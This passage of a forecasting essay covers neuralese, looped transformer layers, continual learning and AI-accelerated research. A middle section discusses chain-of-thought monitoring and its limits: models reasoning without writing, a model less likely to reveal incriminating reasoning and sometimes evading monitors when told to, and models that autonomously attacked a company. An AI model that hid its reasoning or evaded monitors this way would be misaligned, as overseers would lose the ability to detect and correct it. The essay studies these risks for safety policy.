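To undo a bad update, the provider needs saved copies of the earlier adapter. Thirty daily versions of a 20 GB adapter take up 600 GB per user. Restoring a two-week-old version also removes everything useful the model has learned since, unless the provider has kept the corrections and trains on them again without the bad one. With text notes, an editor can delete the bad line.

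### Carrying lessons over to the next model

An adapter is a set of changes to particular weights, so it may be useless once those weights change. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple's on-device model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. The paper studied adapters that had learned how 19 people tag films. When a new generation of the base model arrived with different layers and a different vocabulary, the adapters no longer fitted. Replacing them with a general film-tagging adapter lowered accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points. Even after a minor update, where the old adapter still loaded, accuracy fell by 7 points, and the model got 23% of its previously correct answers wrong. *ReLoRA* (2026) also finds that old adapters work unreliably on a changed model, and notes that retraining all of them delays the launch of the services that use them.

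Retraining restores the accuracy, but only if someone has kept the data. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang and Antognini, 2024) uses artificial examples instead, because a cloud provider may not be allowed to store its clients' data. Heirloom has the old personalised model tag the films again and trains a new adapter to match its answers, so the phone doesn't have to keep the user's own tags. The result stayed within 1.7 points of retraining on the user's tags. For a four-billion-parameter model, the process took 38 minutes on a phone and used 20% of the battery.

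So an assistant doesn't have to lose what it learned in its weights when a new model comes out. But choosing one of 15 tags is much simpler than editing prose, and retraining with the user's own examples still worked better for writing headlines. The adapters would also have to be moved again for every new model. At one chip-hour per adapter, doing this for a million users would occupy 1,000 chips for six weeks.

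### How long adoption has taken

Looped layers took about eight years to go from the Universal Transformer in 2018 to the reports about Astra, which OpenAI has not fully confirmed. Mixture-of-experts layers took six or seven years. Shazeer and colleagues at Google used them in large language models in January 2017. Press reports in 2023 said that GPT-4 had them, and Google confirmed them for Gemini 1.5 in February 2024. Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning took only about two and a half years. STaR, an early version from March 2022, trained a model on its own written solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model with extensive training of this kind, in September 2024.

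| Method | Early paper | Frontier use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped layers | 2018 | September 2026 (reported) | about 8 years |
| Mixture-of-experts | January 2017 | March 2023 (reported) or February 2024 (confirmed) | 6 to 7 years |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | March 2022 | September 2024 | 2.5 years |

These delays depend heavily on the starting point. Looping took about a year and a half to reach a frontier model if we count from Huginn in early 2025. The figures also include years when few people worked on the idea, and they exclude every method that never reached one of these models.

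Still, the differences in how quickly they spread make sense, because some required more changes than others. Training a model to reason in writing required no new network design, and existing inference software could run the trained model. Mixture-of-experts layers required developers to split a model across many chips in a new way. So looping and feedback alongside words should spread faster than personal weights, which require changes to serving, testing and data storage all at once.

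### Whether AI now shortens the path

Past delays may be a poor guide to future ones because AI now does much of the work. According to InfoCity, earlier models "played a substantial role" in training Astra, a first for an OpenAI model.

AI agents are well suited to some of these steps. Lu and colleagues judged most of their changes by whether the faster software produced exactly the same output as before, and an agent can run such a test thousands of times without human help. Agents can also set up small training runs to test whether a design scales, and convert an existing model to try the design out. Engineering that took a year, like the work between Ouro and Dory, might take weeks.

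Other steps take time however quickly somebody writes the code. Astra's training used more than 100,000 GPUs, and large experiments compete for the same chips. Suppose adoption takes 24 months, with 12 for software and small experiments, six for the main training run and six for testing and release. If AI makes the first part five times as fast, the total becomes

12/5 + 6 + 6 = 14.4 months

Even if the software work took no time, 12 months would remain. Converting an existing model would also shorten training, which would help looping and latent feedback most. Personal weights would benefit less, because better code can reduce the memory they need, but developers can't use it to find out in a week how an assistant behaves after a year of learning from its user.

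## Losing readable reasoning, and whether developers will hold back

Developers may decide against neuralese even if it works and they can afford it, mainly because people can read a written chain of thought but not a hidden state.

### What readable reasoning is good for

Developers use automated monitors, often language models themselves, to read a model's reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs. Models that misbehave often write down what they intend, and Korbak and colleagues cite phrases such as "Let's hack". Reading the reasoning also helps developers notice when a test is broken or when a model has recognised that it is being tested.

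Readable reasoning also helps after an incident. In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kahn reports that Peter Wildeford, a policy expert, believes reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in an outside investigation, said the investigation had relied heavily on the chains of thought.

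But a chain of thought is an incomplete record, because it omits whatever the model computes within its forward passes. A model that can multiply 17 by 24 in one pass may write only "408", and it may also reach a decision without writing down the reason. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish between a model that has to write out its reasoning to complete a task and one that merely tends to, since different training could remove the tendency. If a task doesn't require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model's intentions are harmless. Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, the text may omit the part a monitor is looking for.

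A model with greater serial depth has to write less. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing in sequence. A 120-layer model needs at least nine forward passes, so it must write at least eight tokens before it finishes. A 240-layer model needs at least five passes and four tokens, and a 1,000-layer model can finish in one pass without writing any. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve some planning problems, so a shallow network would probably struggle to plan much without writing.

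Memory can also lengthen hidden reasoning. If the magazine's assistant stored its conclusions in a neural memory and built on them the next day, its chain of hidden reasoning would grow daily. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the depth of a model with a persistent, unreadable memory as unbounded.

### The 2025 position paper

The July 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues had authors at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety organisations. Four of its authors later took part in the dispute over Astra: Pachocki, Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research.

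They called readable reasoning a valuable but fragile opportunity, and described four ways developers could lose it:

- More reinforcement learning could make the reasoning drift away from legible English, since the reward depends only on the answer.
- Training the reasoning directly, for example to be shorter or less offensive, could make it a less faithful record.
- Training the final answers could change the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both.
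- New architectures could let models reason without writing. The examples they cited were Coconut and Huginn.

The paper recommended that developers create tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and take them into account when deciding what to train and release. It suggested that a developer with a less monitorable architecture consider whether to proceed, and explain the decision in the system card if it releases the model. It did not call for a ban, and it warned that a firm commitment to preserve today's chain of thought could hinder better safety methods.

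### The alarm over Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported on Astra's recurrent depth. According to Hashim, Greenblatt wrote that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt inferred from the article that the amount of looping was limited, and worried most that OpenAI would scale it up until the model reasoned almost entirely in hidden states. Kokotajlo responded with a string of expletives. Shlegeris warned that OpenAI could massively increase the recurrence, which would destroy chain-of-thought monitoring.

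Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. However, the red line was an informal norm. The 2025 paper had set no limit on depth, so a small amount of looping did not violate its recommendations, though it went against what many safety researchers expected.

Pachocki replied about four hours after the story appeared, saying that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's and that confused reporting could set off a race towards unmonitorable models. This reassured some critics, according to the reactions collected in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, called it "great news". Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but still found the direction worrying and urged him to help set an industry-wide standard. According to Kahn, several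 experts were less concerned about Astra than about the precedent for other companies.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI disagreed with the whole approach, arguing that readable reasoning was always too fragile to be the basis of long-term safety. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early when nothing can replace it. Achiam may be right about the long term, but Shavit has the stronger argument about what to do now, because investigators were still relying on chains of thought that summer.

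### Whether a loop is just another layer

Astral Codex Ten defends OpenAI on the grounds that looping is equivalent to adding ordinary layers. Developers have added layers for years, and nobody objected when GPT-3 had twice as many as GPT-2. The argument holds for a model with a fixed number of passes and without the cache shortcut described earlier.

The objection is that a loop count is much easier to raise than a layer count. An ordinary model with 1,050 layers stores 10.5 times as many layer weights as a 100-layer model of the same width. A 100-layer model that loops its middle 50 layers 20 times also runs 50 + (20 × 50) = 1,050 layers, but it stores no extra weights. Its developer could raise the count for selected requests without outsiders noticing. The extra passes still take computation, and experiments suggest that their benefit levels off. The objection therefore doesn't establish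 that Astra is opaque today, only that a later model could become opaque quickly and unnoticed.

Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 may also make the change look smaller. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. For example, if GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra's predecessor had 80, a 240-layer Astra would be twice as deep as GPT-4 but three times as deep as its predecessor. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even doubling the depth equals years of ordinary growth.

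### What OpenAI measured

Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that the risk is mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol overall. On 9 September, it added a caveat to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

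The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. The decrease also affected monitors with access to actions as well as reasoning, although an OpenAI researcher said these still worked reliably in practice.

The UK AI Security Institute estimated Astra's time horizon on mathematics without written reasoning at about 30 minutes. *Astra is hard to monitor* puts the time horizon expected from Astra's general ability at five to nine minutes, and suggests that something besides greater ability contributed to the higher figure. But the institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate.

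OpenAI staff attributed the decline mainly to greater intelligence, not to the loops. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gave a fuller explanation: reasoning increasingly mixes with communication that developers have to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing out the steps.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), with Pachocki among its authors, found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. The loops could therefore still be a partial cause, which Sheffield and colleagues also consider plausible. However, these measures are indirect. Inc. Russia notes in its summary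 of the study that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, likewise finds that models that predict text better can reliably do more without written reasoning. If so, a ban on neuralese would slow the loss of readable reasoning but not stop it.

### Proposed limits on opaque reasoning

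Most proposals since September ask companies to disclose more or to make a joint commitment. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks them to share evidence on how architecture and training affect monitorability. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report serial depth, which can be calculated from a model's design before training. Kokotajlo, Adler and several OpenAI researchers called for companies to adopt a shared standard or commitment.

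The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, until other methods give similar insight. The advice applies only "all else equal", so it doesn't cover cases where neuralese would make a model much better.

In its system card for Astra, OpenAI promises not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. *Astra is hard to monitor* calls this vague and asks OpenAI to specify the limit. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Until such standards exist, he expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate*. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, reads Pachocki's essay as saying that OpenAI would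 hold back further scaling on its own if necessary.

A rule could limit a model's architecture or require a minimum score on monitoring tests. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* includes an argument for doing both, because test scores alone would overestimate safety. Limiting depth alone would not be enough either, because depth, as Sheffield and colleagues define it, stays the same even if reinforcement learning makes a model's written reasoning unintelligible.

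Measuring a model's depth also requires judging whether people can read its intermediate states. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a passage and refines it over many steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that it is 28.6 times as deep as a comparable ordinary model if its intermediate states are unreadable, but only 1.1 times as deep if they are readable. A depth limit without a rule for such cases would let companies choose the lower figure.

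### Whether competition would force adoption

Many forecasters expect competition to decide whether developers adopt neuralese. If it makes models much better, a company that refuses it will lose customers to one that uses it, so all of them will adopt it. If the gain is small, the loss of oversight may be enough to deter them.

Public experiments have found only modest gains from looping and latent feedback, and long silent reasoning still does worse than written reasoning. Astral Codex Ten asked Claude Fable to estimate the benefit of doubling a model's layers. The estimate was about 0.25 of a model generation for adding new layers and 0.03 for looping existing ones. These figures are a language model's guesses, but they fit the modest gains in the experiments.

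Yet OpenAI reportedly adopted looping a year after its chief scientist co-signed a warning about such architectures. So a modest gain can be enough for a developer to adopt one when the expected loss of oversight is also modest. OpenAI says it limited the loops to keep the reasoning legible, which is some evidence of restraint, but outsiders can't tell how many passes it would have used without that limit.

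Companies have reasons to keep reasoning readable, since it makes faults easier to find and incidents easier to investigate, and lets customers see why a prompt failed. But much of the benefit goes to the public. Suppose dropping readable reasoning would save a company $1 billion a year and cost it $600 million in harder debugging and lost business. The company would gain $400 million, even if the added risk to the public were valued at $2 billion.

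*On keeping chains of thought monitorable* uses the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep reasoning readable, and points out that no company wants to be the only one giving it up. Inc. Russia gives an example from earlier OpenAI research, in which a smaller model with long written reasoning sometimes matched a larger one that wrote little. The smaller model was easier to monitor but took more computation. Under a shared rule, companies would still bear this tax, but it would no longer put them at a competitive disadvantage.

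The deterrent may also weaken over time. If better pretraining makes written reasoning less informative anyway, a company gives up less by switching to neuralese. Training might counteract this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) deliberately degraded monitorability in three models, then improved it in all three by rewarding reasoning that was informative about the models' answers. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability to become a bottleneck for responsible developers soon, because the harm a misaligned model can do grows with its abilities.

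Developers may never face a single decision between words and neuralese. They could go from two passes to three and then to four, each time gaining a little capability and losing a little readability. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not very worried about a model twice as deep as GPT-4, but was worried about this kind of gradual increase. Without a shared limit, developers would therefore probably adopt neuralese if the gain were large, and might still adopt it if the gain were small.

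### Invention and deployment

A forecast of when neuralese will work is not a forecast of when a company will release it. The two are related by

P(released by a date) = P(works by then) × P(released by then, if it works)

Suppose, for illustration, that by some date there is a 20% chance that neuralese works with a large gain and a 30% chance that it works with a small one. The probability of invention is then 50%. If companies would release it by that date in 90% of the large-gain cases and 40% of the small-gain cases, the probability of release is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 30%. A binding agreement could lower the probability of release without changing that of invention.

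Companies can also use a model internally long before they release it, as in *AI 2027*, where the neuralese breakthrough first benefits the company's own research. A forecast of public release would miss this period. Even a release may not show how the model reasons, because companies keep their architectures secret. The public learned of Astra's loops from an anonymous source.

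## Whether these changes would speed up AI progress

Better models already arrive every few months, so neuralese or continual learning would speed up AI progress only if it brought new abilities sooner than the existing trend would. How much sooner depends on whether the gain is one-time or keeps growing.

### A jump or a faster trend

Researchers often measure progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose the time horizon is eight hours and doubles every four months. One new method might quadruple the time horizon once without changing the doubling time, while another might bring no immediate gain but cut the doubling time to two months.

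| Months after the change | No new method | Horizon quadruples once | Doubling time halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 32 hours | 8 hours |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 32 |
| 8 | 32 | 128 | 128 |
| 12 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
| 24 | 512 | 2,048 | 32,768 |

Quadrupling equals two doublings, which would have taken eight months anyway, so progress stays eight months ahead of the old trend from then on. In general,

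months saved = doubling time × log₂(size of the jump)

With the shorter doubling time, the lead grows by a month every month. Under the formula, a jump saves less time when progress is already fast. If the horizon were already doubling every two months, quadrupling it would save only four months.

According to Epoch AI, reasoning models brought both a one-time jump in capability and a trend two to three times as fast. But a faster trend may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the best-known time horizon data, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, because developers can raise that share from a low level only once.

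The published gains from looping look like a small jump. The most favourable controlled comparison, in *SMELT*, projected a saving of around 20% at larger budgets, which would make each unit of computation go 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as far. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), its host Dwarkesh Patel put the growth of frontier training compute at more than fourfold a year. At that rate, developers get 1.25 times as much computation by waiting

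12 × log 1.25 / log 4 ≈ 1.9 months

Looping would save about two months if the result held for frontier models. In one experiment, latent feedback helped as much as adding about 50% more training text. By the same calculation, latent feedback would save about three and a half months, before accounting for the extra training passes it requires.

Even these figures may overstate the effect on the trend, which already includes earlier inventions such as mixture-of-experts layers and trained reasoning. A new method may just keep the trend going. Patel argues that compute can't keep growing this fast beyond the decade, and that progress will then have to come mostly from better algorithms. Neuralese could then be very valuable without making progress faster than it is today.

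### What holds models back

An acceleration lasts only if one gain leads to further gains. The usual argument is that models do badly at real work because they can't learn from it. If they could, the argument goes, copies of a model could pool what they learned, and the better models would then speed up AI research.

Patel's evidence for the first step comes from spending more than 100 hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and co-write essays. Patel rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. The models picked up Patel's preferences during a session but lost them when it ended. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Patel expected that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, and thought that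 more training data would do little to change this without continual learning.

Ryan Greenblatt replied under the essay that something other than a lack of on-the-job learning limits AI on most useful tasks. In software engineering, models at that time couldn't match a person who had three hours, usually because they were poor agents or got confused. A person has little time to learn on the job in three hours, so this is good evidence that other weaknesses mattered more then. Greenblatt also thought that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast problems, but that nobody offered it as an easy product.

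Others expect larger models and longer context to bring the same gains as continual learning, as the section on memory described. A result from Astra supports this view. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 99.9% when the software kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% when it didn't. Keeping the reasoning raised the score by 37 points without any change to the weights. But a game is much shorter than six months of work with a magazine editor, so the result doesn't show whether context is enough for a job.

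Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers some support for Patel. Using data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google, Naam finds that models handle much shorter tasks there than benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's internal work, models' time horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of benchmark results would predict. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work. If much of that mess is unwritten knowledge about a company and its projects, continual learning would help, though it would help less with vague instructions or work whose quality is hard to judge.

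### Pooling what the copies learn

Patel points out that while a person learns one job at a time, copies of a model could work in many jobs at once and combine what they learned, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. Such a system might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, even if nobody improved its algorithms. Patel therefore thinks something like an intelligence explosion could come from wide deployment, without AI speeding up AI research.

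If 10,000 copies of a model each worked for a year, they would gather 10,000 years of experience, but much of it would overlap. The hundredth copy doing bookkeeping would mostly learn what the first 99 already knew, and some lessons would apply to only one employer. Pooling what the copies learned would therefore broaden the model's abilities quickly, but the gains would slow once copies had covered most kinds of work, unless the model discovered things that no human worker knows.

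Greenblatt considers how much computation AI would need to learn from experience. He estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while training runs would soon use 10²⁷, enough for about 3,300 lifetimes. If an AI could learn as much from each experience as the best people do, with the same amount of computation, developers would already have enough chips for vastly superhuman systems. Greenblatt infers that AI will either learn less from each experience or need more computation for it. If it needed 100 times as much, 10²⁷ operations would cover only about 33 lifetimes, and the supply of chips would limit pooled learning.

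Merging weights that different copies have updated separately is also a practical problem, as earlier sections describe, but shared updates avoid it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* expects that providers will first compute updates offline and give them to many users, which would pool experience before any assistant learned continuously. Patel likewise expects companies to release a flawed early version. If so, the gains would arrive over several releases and might look much like the existing trend.

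### The route through AI research

Pooling matters less if better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this as a loop:

more capable AI → more research labour → more total research effort → more capable AI

The effect of a breakthrough on the pace of AI progress depends on how much further improvement each gain in capability produces. Suppose neuralese raises a model's capability by one step, and each step lets AI add r further steps on top of the normal trend. If r = 0.5, the total gain is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 steps, so the feedback doubles the initial one-time jump and then fades out. If r = 1.2, the additions are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on, each larger than the last, so neuralese sets off a lasting acceleration.

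Nobody knows the value of r. Research needs chips for experiments as well as people or AI to design them, so a shortage of chips could limit what extra labour achieves. Some algorithms may also show their value only in larger models, which labour alone can't provide. Davidson considers the recent evidence at Anthropic, described below, a moderate reason to expect the loop to sustain itself, but says it could still fade. Even if it does, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

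Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting online, disputes that continual learning would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) any closer between 2026 and 2028. Nesov argues that pretraining gives a model broad abilities, but that the compute available in 2026 can't make them strong enough for AGI. Reinforcement learning can produce superhuman skills, as results at the International Mathematical Olympiad suggest, but only in areas where developers have built suitable tasks by hand. Nesov concludes that AGI would need reinforcement learning that works as generally as pretraining does.

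An assistant that learned its editor's taste would not provide that. Nesov expects continual learning to increase the use of AI and help pay for much larger training systems around 2028 to 2030, which might bring AGI closer later on. But Nesov makes an exception for models that apply reinforcement learning to themselves to gain new skills. This exception matters because SEAL was a small step in that direction, and Greenblatt imagines continual learning as this kind of process, with a model judging its own attempts and updating on the results. Nesov's objection therefore applies to better memory but not to self-directed training. It is also about when AGI arrives, and a model well short of AGI can still speed up research.

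### Whether automated coding comes first

Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Patel's essay, expects AI research to speed up before continual learning arrives, the reverse of the usual order. He expects AI to reach the superhuman coder milestone first, which means doing the coding work of AI research far faster and more cheaply than the best engineers. Algorithmic progress would then speed up, and speed up again once AI automated the rest of the research. Flexible learning on the job, which might seem as far off as 2032, would arrive within months of that point.

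Suppose continual learning still needs four years of research at today's pace when AI research is automated. If automated research runs eight times as fast, that work would take six months. Continual learning would then be a result of the acceleration, and a lack of progress on it in 2026 or 2027 would be weak evidence against fast progress overall. Greenblatt agrees with part of this and expects AI research to be fully automated before AI learns as efficiently as the best people.

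The argument assumes that AI can reach the milestone with notes and fixed weights. That is plausible for coding, where a program can test the result. It is less clear for choosing experiments, a skill researchers develop over years of seeing which ideas fail. If that skill is hard to acquire without lasting learning, automation could stall before the point where Kokotajlo's acceleration begins.

### What METR found at Anthropic

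The best test of these arguments so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing and staffing, and internal surveys.

They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

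*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance alone would have raised it to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Anthropic staff reported far larger effects on their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure for an earlier model a few months before. The ratings came from interviews and informal Slack polls, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

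The amount of code merged at Anthropic is a better indication. Contributors merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, explains that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher gets done.

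The acceleration fits Kokotajlo's order better than Patel's. AI was helping substantially with research before any frontier developer is known to have released a model that learns in use. Researchers mainly used it as an assistant. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The second half of Kokotajlo's argument, that flexible learning soon follows, remains untested. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a new architecture or learning method could be among the remaining causes of the acceleration.

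It is also hard to tell whether the rise will last. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased models continued the faster growth, which makes that reading much less convincing. But Lorica adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

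A year of data is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that it will keep speeding up. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Davidson thinks the result rules out the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, in which research can't speed up unless compute growth does. It doesn't rule out a shortage of compute later, when AI has made research labour even cheaper.

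If the pace of AI progress has doubled, a one-time gain saves half as much time as before, so looping might save one month instead of two.

### How much looping contributed to Astra

Some coverage attributed much of Astra's performance to looping. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a Chinese news article, called looping a trump card that explained the model's strength. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and large bets across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Astra's very large training run and help from earlier models probably contributed too.

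Whether Astra improves on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, depends on the test. On OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. But in an internal test by the software company GitLab, Astra solved 63.3% of coding tasks, compared with 76.7% for Sol.

Raschka gives Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 7.8%. If Sol took the standard test, which discards reasoning between moves, its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. In that case, 55 points of Astra's gain over Sol came from the model, and the other 37 came from the software that preserved its reasoning.

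Astra's shorter output may be a sign of looping. GitLab found that Astra used 42.7% fewer tokens per run than Sol, and NVIDIA's Dory had a similar reduction when it made four passes instead of one. But a larger ordinary model would also need less written reasoning, and reinforcement learning can teach a model to be brief.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was still slightly ahead of Astra on a broad index of benchmarks at Astra's release. Nobody has reported that Fable 5.1 uses loops, although Anthropic keeps its architecture secret. If it doesn't, developers can reach this level without them. This comparison and the modest savings in controlled experiments make it unlikely that looping explains most of Astra's improvement, but there isn't enough public evidence to estimate its share.

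### What a controlled comparison would need

To measure the effect of looping, OpenAI would have to train two models that differed only in their loops. Both would need the same data, training compute, number of weights and reinforcement learning, and the same tools and computation per task during testing. Training a second Astra would be extremely expensive, so smaller pairs like those in *SMELT* are more realistic.

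Changing the number of passes in one finished model takes much less compute, but the result can be misleading. Digisensus' *Looping Transformers on Top Open-Source Models* repeated some middle layers of two Qwen3.8 models without retraining them. Accuracy never rose by more than chance could explain, and some settings made it worse. Data and scale can't explain the result, because the weights stayed the same. But these models had never been trained to use a second pass, so the test is weak evidence about Astra. Switching off Astra's loops could overstate their importance, because a model trained with several passes may do badly with one. That test would be fairer if OpenAI had varied the number of passes during training, as NVIDIA did with Dory.

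The comparison also needs repeated runs. When the Digisensus team ran the unmodified 27-billion-parameter model twice on the same 12,032 questions, 233 answers changed, although accuracy moved by only 0.06 points. Separately trained models differ more, because training involves chance.

Even perfect measurements might not be enough to determine how much of a model's improvement comes from looping. Suppose a model scores 60 without loops or new data, 63 with loops, 68 with new data and 74 with both. Loops add three points with the old data and six with the new. Three of the 14 points gained in total appear only when the developer makes both changes, and how to divide those three between loops and data is a matter of convention.

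Researchers would have to repeat the comparison at several training budgets to find out whether looping gives a one-time jump or a faster trend. The gain would be a jump if loops saved the same share of computation at every budget, but if the share kept growing, each increase in budget would bring slightly more progress than before. In *SMELT*, the saving roughly doubled as the budget grew tenfold. This hints that looping could affect the trend, but the projection for larger budgets is too uncertain to settle the question.

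## How forecasters have put probabilities on such breakthroughs

In an online discussion in July 2025, Kokotajlo tentatively estimated the chance of a breakthrough such as neuralese or continual learning: "Maybe like 8%/yr?" He had once given AGI a double-digit chance of arriving in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. By that summer he doubted that companies could reach AGI just by shifting resources to reinforcement learning on software tasks, but he still gave some credence to new breakthroughs.

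### What the 8% covers

The 8% annual figure covers breakthroughs of any kind, with neuralese and online learning as examples. A breakthrough counts only if it leads to superhuman coders within a year or two, once developers have scaled it up and refined it. A looping method that saves a fifth of the training compute wouldn't qualify, nor would an assistant that learns an editor's taste but is no better at AI research. The chance that a developer merely releases a model with neuralese could therefore be well above 8% a year.

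An annual probability like this is a hazard rate, the chance that something happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. Over n years it adds up to

P(breakthrough within n years) = 1 − (1 − 0.08)ⁿ

An 8% chance of a breakthrough each year gives a 22% chance of at least one over three years and 34% over five. Multiplying 8% by the number of years would give 24% and 40%, which is too high because it counts cases with breakthroughs in several years more than once.

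Superhuman coders would come after the breakthrough. If the delay is two years, the breakthrough has to happen within the next year for superhuman coders to exist three years from now.

| Years from the start | Breakthrough has happened | Superhuman coders, one-year delay | Superhuman coders, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 15% | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 22% | 15% | 8% |
| 5 | 34% | 28% | 22% |
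| 10 | 57% | 53% | 49% |

These columns leave out superhuman coders that arrive through ordinary progress, which makes the condition harder to apply as time passes. By the summer of 2026, Kokotajlo expected existing trends to produce automated coding around 2028. An invention made at the end of 2026 might therefore come a year or two before superhuman coders even if it contributed nothing to them. The invention should count only if superhuman coders would have come later without it.

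### Whether the rate stays the same

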